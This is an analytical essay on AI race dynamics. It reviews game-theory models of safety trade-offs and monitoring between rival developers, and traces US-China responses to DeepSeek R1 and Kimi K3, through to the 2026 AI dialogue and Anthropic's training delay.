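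## Does knowing who is ahead calm a race or speed it up?

Suppose benchmarks, releases and leaks do show AI rivals who is ahead. In bargaining models of war, rivals can settle once their estimates of relative strength are close enough to each other. Most models of technology races leave out settlements, so each developer chooses only how fast or how carefully to build. When rivals can't make a deal, accurate information makes the race more dangerous in some of these models and leads the weaker rival to give up in others.

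### Why more information can raise the risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a safety level from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Safety slows a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest capability minus safety. The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, the result is a disaster for everyone.

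A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and both know that the leader is ahead by 0.2. If the leader chose complete safety, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.8. The leader would cut its own safety in response, the follower would cut again, and so on. This stops when the leader's safety has fallen to 0.2, because the follower could then win only by taking no precautions at all, which would make a disaster certain. So the risk of disaster is 80%. With a lead of 0.8, it would be 20%. In general, the leader's safety is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

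If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses a safety level of x/(1 + e), again up to 1. A capable team is more careful because it expects to be ahead, while a weak one takes more risks. If the teams don't even know their own capabilities, both choose μ/(2e), up to 1. Averaging over every possible pair of teams gives the following risks of disaster.

| Enmity (e) | Range of capability (μ) | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Both know both capabilities |
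|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

When μ is at least 1 + e, the risk is (1 + e)²/(3μ²) if teams know only their own capability and e/μ − e²/(3μ²) if they know both. The first risk shrinks faster as μ grows. If teams know only their own capability, the race is dangerous only when the winner is weak, which means both teams are weak. If they know both capabilities, the race is dangerous whenever the teams are close in capability, which happens more often than both being weak.

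Armstrong and colleagues summarise their result by saying that more information increases the danger. In the body of the paper, they acknowledge an exception, shown in the fourth row: when enmity and μ are both low, learning the rival's capability makes the race safer. Developers test their own models before release, so the column in which teams know nothing matters little for AI in practice. Of the last two columns, neither is always safer.

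### How luck changes the result

In that model, the team with the best score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of its assumptions but added luck. If one state is ahead by d, after subtracting each state's safety from its capability, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−m × d)),

where m measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.2 gives a 60% chance of winning if m is 2, a 77% chance if m is 6 and a 98% chance if m is 20.

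In the model's main example, telling both states each other's capabilities makes a disaster more likely if m is above about 6 and less likely if m is below that. The table shows why by giving the model's solution for two states that know each other's capabilities, with enmity at its maximum.

| Decisiveness (m) | Risk of disaster if the states are level | If one leads by 0.5 | If one leads by 1 |
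|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 8% | 8% |
| 6 | 67% | 52% | 19% |
| 20 | 90% | 59% | 14% |

Two evenly matched states each choose a safety level of 2/m, where a higher m means that cutting safety improves a state's chances more. When m is 20, even a small cut helps greatly, so both states give up almost all safety. When m is 2, the same cut gains too little to be worth the danger, so neither cuts safety. In that second case, a known gap between the states adds some risk, because the follower cuts safety while the leader takes full precautions.

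If capabilities are secret, states become more careful only slowly as m falls. A weak state still takes risks because it assumes its rival is probably stronger. If capabilities are public, evenly matched states become careful much faster, so openness is safer when luck matters a lot.

Emery-Xu and colleagues think races become more decisive as they near their end. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries still published important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments knew enough to forecast when a bomb would be ready. The United States was spending 0.4% of its national income on its bomb project by 1944. It went ahead with the first test even though the physicist Edward Teller still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

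If Emery-Xu and colleagues are right, openness about capabilities is safer early in a race and secrecy is safer near the end. In 2023 they criticised talk of imminent human-level AI as hype, citing experts who thought it was decades away. METR found that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as before, which makes it harder to assume the AI race is still in its early phase. But nobody can measure m directly. Emery-Xu and colleagues infer it from how certain the people involved sound, and developers have commercial reasons to sound certain.

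Two historical cases illustrate the theory. Before Sputnik, President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme low priority. The launch showed that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, and the United States sped up and put its own satellite into orbit four months later. South Africa, by contrast, secretly built six nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1990. Its rivals did not know how far behind they were, and no race followed.

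The missile gap fits the theory less well. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous build-up by credibly revealing its true capabilities, but the Americans kept building after they learned that they were far ahead.

If the loser's work is dangerous too, each state in the model bears only part of the danger it creates, so both choose less safety. This case is probably closer to AI, where a company can cause an accident with a powerful internal AI system even if a competitor eventually wins.

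### Why a distant follower may give up

An older branch of economics studies races in which firms choose how much effort to make but cannot skimp on safety. In the main model of *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987), the leader makes more effort than the follower, and efforts rise as the gap between the firms narrows.

A small example shows the same pattern. Two firms compete for a prize of 100, which goes to the first to complete all its remaining stages. In each round, one firm completes a stage, and each firm's chance of doing so equals its share of their total spending in that round.

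| Stages left (leader, follower) | Leader spends | Follower spends |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 25 | 25 |
| 1, 2 | 14 | 5 |
| 1, 3 | 1.4 | 0.07 |

When both firms have one stage left, each spends 25 and makes 25 on average. If the follower has two stages left, winning the next round only brings it to that even contest, so the round is worth 25 to it. The leader gets the whole prize if it wins the round and falls back to the even contest if it loses, so the round is worth 75 to the leader. The follower therefore spends less, and the leader doesn't need to spend as much to stay ahead. If the follower is two stages behind, both almost stop spending.

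A leader who wrongly believes the race is close will work much harder than necessary. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Albert Einstein, who said after the Second World War that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

The race does not necessarily become safer when the follower gives up. In an earlier model, from *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985), the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. An AI company in that position would go as fast as its own profits justified, which might still be too fast for everyone else.

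A follower that can gamble on a dangerous shortcut may also stay in the race. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies when states use a technology before they have learned to make it safe. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the follower is not very capable, the follower uses the risky technology only if it catches up. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, an earlier version of this work found that a larger gap makes the race safer when hostility is low but more dangerous when it is high.

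The models mostly agree that a decisive race is worst when the rivals are nearly level. They disagree about whether a distant follower will give up or gamble. A government that thought losing the AI race would be nearly as bad as a disaster would have more reason to gamble, and proof that it was far behind could make it more reckless.

### What people do when they fall behind

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested this with 338 people recruited online. Each played a company in a race against one other player. In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps and also earned them more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.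 The player ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split them.

A player who won or tied after choosing unsafe development could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. For example, a player in the 60% group who chose unsafe development in half the rounds had a 30% chance of a setback.

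The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no difference. Players' attitudes to risk, measured beforehand, also did not predict who would choose unsafe development. The researchers then looked for patterns they had not planned to test.

The clearest pattern was imitation. When the players were level, seeing the opponent choose unsafe development raised by 80–90% the odds that a player who had just chosen safe development would switch to unsafe development. This would turn a 50% chance into about 65%. People who chose unsafe development in the first round were also more likely to choose it later.

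The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen safe development, each step of lead cut the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. If a level player had a 50% chance of choosing unsafe development, a player two steps behind would have a 64% chance and a player two steps ahead a 36% chance. A pattern this strong would turn up by chance about 5% of the time, or 11% in an analysis that left out first-round choices. When a player had just chosen unsafe development and the opponent had chosen safe, a lead slightly raised the estimated odds of another unsafe choice.

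The rules may also explain part of the effect. Setbacks affected only players who won or tied, so someone who expected to lose could take the higher payments from unsafe development without worrying about a setback. A real AI disaster, however, would probably harm the loser too. Because every player could see who was ahead, the experiment cannot show whether players would have been more careful without that information.

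Contests with public leaderboards come closer to testing this. Lemus and Marshall (2021), in *Dynamic Tournament Design*, studied contests on Kaggle, where data scientists compete to make the best predictions, and also ran contests for students. A leaderboard can discourage people near the bottom and spur on those near the top, but they found that on average it improved the results. This suggests that AI rankings could speed up a race overall even if some developers get discouraged. But these contests involved little danger, so they don't show whether people who can see a ranking also become less careful.

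### Watching what a rival does

A developer can know exactly how strong its rival is without knowing whether the rival is still building. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modelled two firms that develop a dangerous technology at the same speed until they stop. A firm that stops cannot start again. Each firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. While either firm is developing, a disaster could end both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, that risk disappears and they can keep selling what they have built.

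If each firm sees at once when the other stops, neither will go past the point where it would want to stop if its rival had just stopped there. Either firm can safely stop at that point because it knows the other will notice and do the same.

In practice, it takes time to find out that a rival has stopped. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, continued development would cause a disaster after about a year on average. A year's progress raises a firm's profits by about 65% and cuts its rival's by about 22%, and firms discount future profits by 10% a year. Each firm can expect profits worth 10 times its current annual profit if both stop now, but only 1.2 times if neither ever stops.

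| Average time to notice that a rival has stopped | Value of stopping first | Value if the rival stops first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4.7 | 6.9 |
| 1 month | 9.1 | 9.6 |

Each firm would rather the other stopped first, because it could then build a lead before the other noticed. When noticing takes a month, this advantage is worth only about half a year's profit, and each month that both firms keep racing costs each slightly more than that. So neither has much reason to keep racing for long, and on average they go only a little past the point where they would stop with perfect monitoring. If noticing took more than 15 years on average, both firms might race until disaster struck. This limit is so long only because the race in the example is so dangerous.

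Monitoring works here without correcting anyone's beliefs about relative strength. The firms are level as long as both keep building, and both know how profitable and how dangerous the technology is. Each is unsure only whether the other has stopped. An inspector who checked that a data centre had stopped training new models could remove this doubt without learning how good the existing models were. A benchmark score measures how good a model is but doesn't show whether its developer is training a better one. Checking only whether training has stopped also avoids the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race, where two teams that discover they are nearly level abandon their precautions.

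Modestly faster monitoring can backfire if the firms don't trust each other, even when a larger improvement would help. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a firm that suspects its rival will never stop. Suppose each firm in the example thinks there is only about an 8% chance that the other would ever stop. If noticing that a rival has stopped takes more than about 2.3 years on average, both may still stop on an agreed date, because waiting for proof would be too dangerous. If it takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, waiting for proof becomes attractive, and both wait until disaster strikes. Below seven months, a firm may be willing to stop first because a reasonable rival would follow quickly.

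Real AI developers could restart after a pause. Fudenberg and Koh acknowledge that the limit on how far firms go would then no longer hold. Firms might race past it because each expects the other to resume, or they might stop earlier because each could punish the other by resuming.

### How a release delay weakens a joint slowdown

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models rival firms that see each other's progress after a delay and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady pace, slower than the firms' top speed. A disaster can happen only if the best technology gets ahead of safety research. In a joint slowdown, both firms advance at the pace of safety research and face no risk.

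The firms can enforce the agreement themselves, without a court. Each keeps to the slower pace as long as it sees its rival doing the same, and races forever if the rival breaks the deal. But each firm sees only what its rival has released. If safety research moves at half the firms' top speed and new models stay internal for ten months, a firm that secretly speeds up will be five months ahead before its rival finds out. The rival can then race too, but it cannot close the gap.

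The table applies their formulas to an example in which safety research again moves at half speed. A year of full-speed development raises a firm's profits by about 22% and cuts its rival's by about 10%. Firms discount future profits by 30% a year.

| Annual risk of disaster if technology gets ahead of safety research | Longest release delay at which the slowdown holds |
|---|---|
| Under 5% | None |
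| 5.5% | 5 months |
| 6% | 10 months |
| 9% | 6 years |
| 10% or more | Any |

If the risk of disaster is low, a firm gains from racing even if its rival will discover this at once, so monitoring cannot sustain a slowdown. If the risk is high, neither firm wants to get ahead of safety research anyway. Monitoring matters between these extremes, but how much it matters depends heavily on the exact risk. Raising the risk from 5.5% to 6% doubles the delay in detecting a race that the firms can tolerate. Nobody can estimate the risk of an AI disaster that precisely, so developers who want a slowdown have good reason to keep the delay short.

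In this model, information about a firm's strength is useful because it also shows whether the firm has kept to the deal, which limits how capable each firm's technology may be. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an inspector inside each company, such as METR, could shorten the delay or remove it. Monitoring makes a slowdown possible, but whatever the delay, both firms may still race because each expects the other to.

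The table is also based on the assumption that internal models bring neither profit nor risk before release. AI companies already use internal models to speed up their own research, so a secret lead could grow instead of staying at five months. A company could also cause a disaster with a model that its rivals have never seen. Both possibilities make a long delay more dangerous than the table shows.

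### When the rivals can make a deal

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a windfall clause to the model of Armstrong and colleagues. Every developer promises in advance to give good causes a share of any enormous profits from AI. The winner then keeps less and the losers get something they value, so developers have less reason to cut corners on safety.

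Suppose two firms each promise to give half of the prize to good causes if they win, and each values a dollar given to good causes at 60% of a dollar it keeps. Enmity is at its maximum, so without this promise a firm gets nothing if its rival wins.

| Known lead | Risk of disaster without the clause | With the clause | Value to the leader without the clause | With the clause | Value to the follower with the clause |
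|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80% | 68% | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 20% | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 0% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.30 |

The leader gains from the clause if its lead is less than 0.8. With a larger lead, it would probably win without a disaster, so it prefers to keep the whole prize. The closest race remains very dangerous even with this clause. If the firms promised the entire prize under the clause, they would have no reason to compete and both would choose complete safety. A leader with a lead of 0.2 would then get 0.6, three times what it could expect without a deal.

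Firms that discover their race is close cut corners if they can only choose how carefully to build, but if they can sign a clause that both will honour, they have more to gain from signing than a leader who is far ahead. Bova and colleagues find that firms seldom want to leave a clause once they learn each other's capabilities, and that this knowledge often makes them willing to accept more clauses.

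This depends on the winner keeping its promise. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a firm with such powerful AI might be able to disrupt any legal proceedings against it, which is the commitment problem again. Rivals who doubt the promise will race as they would without a deal, and accurate news that they are nearly level will make them less careful.

Timing matters too, because rankings change faster than governments negotiate. If two governments learn that the race is close before they have workable terms for a slowdown, each may respond by speeding up. Preparing those terms and the inspections first would give them an alternative.

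How close the AI race is depends on how long it has left, because luck has more time to reverse a lead in a long race. If the race ends within months, the present American lead could be decisive, and the models of races differ on whether the follower would then give up or gamble.

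## What rivals did after DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

Two Chinese AI models, DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July 2026, publicly showed that the American lead over China in AI was smaller than most people had thought. If such releases work as battles do in the learning models, people should have lowered their estimates of the American lead after each one, and the two governments should have become more willing to make a deal. Politicians and company leaders have reasons to sound confident, so their public statements are a poor guide to their private beliefs. But dated statements do at least show what they were willing to admit and when.

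### DeepSeek R1

Before R1, Americans usually measured their lead over China in AI in years. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, some experts put the lead at three years or more, according to Chow (2026) in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*. In May 2024 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, told Bloomberg that the United States was probably two or three years ahead, which he called an eternity. In December, a month before R1, he told ABC that China had caught up remarkably in the previous six months. So people who followed Chinese AI closely had some warning.

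Chinese developers were not claiming to be ahead. In a July 2024 interview, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that people often put the gap between Chinese and American AI at one or two years, but that the real difference was between originality and imitation. He said his company's problem was the American ban on exporting advanced chips, not money.

R1 scored 79.8% on a difficult American school mathematics competition, slightly more than o1, a reasoning model OpenAI had first shown four months earlier. DeepSeek let anyone download R1 and published its training method. It also said that the final training run of the underlying model had cost less than $6 million, excluding earlier research. On 27 January 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value. Gul puts the loss across American technology companies at $1 trillion.

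American estimates of the lead fell quickly. President Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" the same day, and the investor Marc Andreessen compared it to Sputnik. On 31 January Altman wrote that OpenAI would keep producing better models but would have less of a lead than in previous years. In June David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, said China was perhaps three to six months behind, rather than years.

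Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued within days that R1 was less surprising than it looked. He said the cost of reaching a given level of ability had been falling for years, and that DeepSeek's underlying model roughly matched American models seven to ten months older. Amodei gave a figure that others could check, which made his argument more than an excuse. The gap he described was also much smaller than the two or three years Schmidt had suggested the previous spring.

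Most of those who lowered their estimates concluded that they should compete harder. Trump wanted American industry to concentrate on winning. Altman promised to bring some releases forward, and Amodei argued that export controls on chips now mattered even more. In February Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the United States was the leader in AI and intended to remain so. He warned other countries against partnerships with authoritarian governments.

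The American government treated the race as close but was less sure how to compete. In April 2025 it began requiring a licence to sell China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls. In July it said it would grant the licences, and in December Trump agreed to sales of the more powerful H200. Sacks had argued that selling American chips would keep Chinese developers dependent on them.

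OpenAI and its partners had been preparing Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres, for months before R1 came out. Trump announced it on 21 January, the day after R1's release, so it is easy to mistake for a response to R1.

China's leaders acted as though they had yet to win. President Xi Jinping met Liang and other business leaders in February 2025, and in April he told the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership, that China should face up to the gap and redouble its efforts. In July Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI, but his proposal did not include slowing down.

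### Kimi K3

By the start of 2026, many people in the industry already thought China was months behind the United States in AI. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said so in January, though he doubted that Chinese companies could go beyond the frontier. Trump was more confident, and told the World Economic Forum in Davos that month that the United States was leading China by a lot.

Chinese researchers were again cautious. At a conference in Beijing in January, Tang Jie, a founder of Z.ai, said that the gap with the United States might be widening. Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's model development, gave Chinese companies less than a 20% chance of overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic through a fundamental breakthrough in the next three to five years.

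Six months later Moonshot released Kimi K3, and Alibaba showed a strong new model. On 22 July Chow reported, in a newspaper that Alibaba owns, that the American lead seemed to have shrunk from months to weeks, and that this had surprised many in Washington. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Chow, "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on."

The new estimate of a few weeks was probably too low, since K3 was about three months behind by Raschka's measure. By mid-September, after several American releases, Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told ABC News that the gap was "narrow and fragile". That would have been a reasonable description before K3 too.

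It is odd that K3 surprised Washington after R1 had already done so. A well-informed forecaster should be wrong about equally often in each direction, so two surprises would both favour China a quarter of the time by chance. That makes them weak evidence of bias, and people may have forgotten the Chinese models that disappointed. Gul suggests that outsiders are surprised because strong Chinese models tend to come from companies that few of them watch. DeepSeek began as a side project at a hedge fund. The electronics company Xiaomi released its first models in 2025, and within a year they accounted for nearly a fifth of the tokens processed on OpenRouter. An official who learned a lot about DeepSeek from R1 could still overlook a company like Xiaomi.

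Neither release seems to have changed official confidence about who will win very much. If luck typically shifts the lead by about six months before the race ends, as in the earlier example, a two-year lead makes an American victory almost certain, while a lead of four and a half months gives it a 77% chance and a lead of one month only 57%. Officials who accepted the new estimates and had no other evidence should have become much less confident of an American victory.

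They had other evidence, mostly about chips. In November 2026 the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Chinese companies were ordering few H200s because China was trying to build its own chip industry, which he thought was "probably many years behind" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The United States does have an advantage in computing power, so this reasoning may be sound. But Schmidt had also expected chip restrictions to hold China back, and R1 came out anyway. It would be easier to tell a good reason from an excuse if officials said beforehand what Chinese result would change their minds.

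### How much distillation explains

Many Americans have attributed both surprises to distillation, which would make them weaker evidence of Chinese companies' own ability. Sacks said on 28 January 2025 that there was substantial evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, and OpenAI told the Financial Times it had seen signs of this. DeepSeek later said it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, though the web pages in its training data included some text from OpenAI's models.

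DeepSeek's own paper on R1 contains evidence for both sides. The researchers trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, by trial and error, rewarding it for correct answers without first giving it worked examples of reasoning. Its score on the mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%. OpenAI was hiding o1's full reasoning from users, so DeepSeek could hardly have copied that reasoning directly. But the researchers also trained a much smaller model in two ways, and it scored 47% after trial and error and 72.6% after learning from R1's answers. A developer with a weak model can evidently gain a great deal from access to a strong one.

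Later accusations were more specific. In February 2026 Anthropic said three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed about 3.4 million of these to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. On 8 September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of industrial-scale distillation. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

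Reuters reported in November 2026 that people disagreed about how much distillation had helped Chinese developers narrow the gap with American ones. An unnamed American official said Washington considered it the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as standard practice in talks in July. All of these sources had an interest in their answer, and none gave a figure for how large the gap would be without distillation.

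The answer affects what the United States should expect from cutting off access. If distillation is the main cause, protecting American models better should restore much of the lead, and an official who believes this has little reason to offer China anything. If distillation is one factor among several, the same measures would gain the United States some time, but Chinese companies would keep improving.

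Later Chinese models provide a rough test of the distillation explanation. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out two months after the advisory and was closer to the best closed models at release than K3 had been. This is only weak evidence against distillation as the main cause, because Moonshot may have collected the data it needed before September, and nobody outside the companies knows how well the new protections work. If the gap stays the same through several generations of properly protected models, it will be hard to keep blaming distillation. Until then, a confident American can dismiss almost any Chinese success as a copy, much as the generals in the earlier example blamed every defeat on the storm.

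### Competing harder and talking at the same time

Chow reported that after K3, officials in Washington had to decide how tightly to control access to the best American models, whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models at home, and how to get other countries to use American AI. None of these decisions was about an agreement with China, but within ten weeks the two governments had agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI.

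| | Steps to compete harder | Steps towards agreement |
|---|---|---|
| In the year after R1 | American licence requirement for H20 chips, later relaxed; American plan for "winning the race" | Chinese proposal for a global AI organisation |
| July to November 2026, after K3 | American advisory on distillation; Chinese draft export controls; American limits on chips and rented computing power | Dialogue on AI; channel for reporting incidents; understanding on military decisions |

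China's draft export controls, published on 16 October 2026, cover 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. A company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, though foreigners could still use it through a website or app. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. The controls may also reflect growing confidence, since a country far behind has few AI technologies that its rival would want to import.

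On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its own controls. According to AsiaOne, the new rules also cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. It is hard to know how much K3 influenced this. Spying allegations surrounding Nvidia, which China called groundless, had recently increased pressure on Washington to be strict about chips.

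The bargaining formula may explain why two large surprises did not produce a more ambitious deal. A Chinese success makes Americans less confident but the Chinese more confident. Suppose that before K3, American officials put their chance of winning at 85% and Chinese officials, sharing Lin's pessimism, put theirs at 20%. If K3 moved these estimates to 70% and 35%, the sum would still be 105%. Both sides would judge the race much more accurately, but there would be no more room for a settlement than before.

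These percentages are invented, but Chinese statements before both releases were in fact cautious. Those statements suggest that the American lead was like the missile gap in that one side had badly misjudged the race but the other had not made the opposite mistake, so there was little mutual optimism to correct.

### What the Super Intelligence Dialogue has produced

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). On 26 September, after the visit, the two governments announced a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the White House called it the Super Intelligence Dialogue because Trump thinks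 the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. The next round would be in November, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), which used the usual name.

The announcement left out nearly all the details the channel would need to work. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would have to tell the other. In October Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, wrote that negotiators had run out of time in September and would take up specific problems in November. The article, which Wallstreetcn republished as *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, suggests that the two sides first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control over a model, and then settle which incidents each must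 report, how quickly, and what happens if one of them doesn't.

Bessent described similar aims on 10 November. He expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The exchange could become useful if it led to shared tests, since each government has reason to distrust the other's tests. But a week later, nobody had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

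Whether the dialogue took place in November depends on whether the two presidents' meeting in Shenzhen counts. The Korea Times took that meeting to be the promised exchange. The presidents did discuss AI there on 19 November, but *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that they had only an hour for everything, including trade and Iran. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session for officials. On 24 November, the Caixin opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as planned for that month and mentioned no results.

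Xi called for the countries to coordinate against security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump, by contrast, warned that regulation could hold back innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). He had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A government might reason this way if it believed its lead was valuable and a joint slowdown would give that lead away.

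Bessent reported the clearest result on 20 November, saying that Trump and Xi had agreed that a human should be involved before any major military operation that uses AI. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this will work. The agreement extends one from November 2024, when President Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

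None of this limits how fast either country builds AI, so it is not a settlement in the war models' sense. Bessent said that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition", and in the same interview he urged American companies to stay ahead of what he called dangerous Chinese models. The incident channel could still matter later, because a government that wanted to check on a joint slowdown would need people to call on the other side.

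### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic, acting alone, took the only step that directly slowed an AI developer. On 30 November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic would also hold back general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

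Amodei's view of the lead helps explain how Anthropic could favour both strict chip controls and a delay. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he argued that denying China chips would give democracies a buffer, which they could use to build powerful AI more carefully. On this reasoning, a lead is useful partly because it lets the leader slow down, and each unexpected Chinese advance leaves less time to do so.

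The six-week training delay is nearly half as long as the lead over open-weight models that Raschka measured in early December. But Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research, and its internal models are ahead of its released ones. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. If Amodei expected something similar, he did not need much confidence in the American lead to think the delay worthwhile.

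OpenAI is the nearer rival, and testers disagree about which company is ahead. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader in such a close race would take fewer precautions, but Anthropic took more. The delay may have set Anthropic back too little to be a fair test of the model.

Anthropic also did not make the delay depend on what anyone else did, so it was not an offer. A side effect of holding back releases is that rivals will know less about Anthropic's strength, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model a longer release delay makes a joint slowdown harder to sustain.

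### Fear of AI as a rival explanation

Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, but its stated purpose was safety, as was that of most of what the two governments agreed to. Perhaps both would have taken these steps because AI had become frightening, whoever they thought was ahead.

The timing supports this. American and Chinese officials held talks about AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, the same month Schmidt put the American lead at two or three years. The agreement on nuclear weapons also came before R1. So talks required neither a close race nor a surprise. R1 then changed estimates of the lead more than K3 later did, cutting them from years to months, but the two governments hardly cooperated over the next year. Washington learned less from K3, yet an agreement followed within ten weeks.

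Models had become more dangerous in the meantime. Anthropic's Mythos and its successors could find and exploit weaknesses in software, and Chinese models were gaining the same ability. In September 2026, ten days before Xi arrived in Washington, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that AI threatened the country's political security and could be used for cyberattacks. He named Claude and GPT as examples of models that make it easier to turn software flaws into weapons, ABC News reported.

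But relations between the two countries had also improved for other reasons. They had extended a trade truce, and Trump and Xi had begun meeting every few months. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the September summit set up or advanced several working groups, including one on farm trade, and the governments agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. An AI dialogue may have been one of the easier things to add to these agreements.

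Fear and relative strength are also hard to separate, because a rival's models become more frightening as they improve. The United States would gain little from an incident channel with a country whose models were too weak to cause a serious incident. Berkowitz reads the September agreement partly as an acknowledgement that China is a serious competitor. K3 may therefore have encouraged talks by showing that Chinese models could do damage, even if it did not make American officials doubt that the United States would win.

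Fear can make a deal possible even between confident rivals, but only if the deal reduces the danger. An incident channel reduces the risk that an accident or misunderstanding will become a crisis, but it does little about the danger from the race itself. Neither government has yet proposed limiting training. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.
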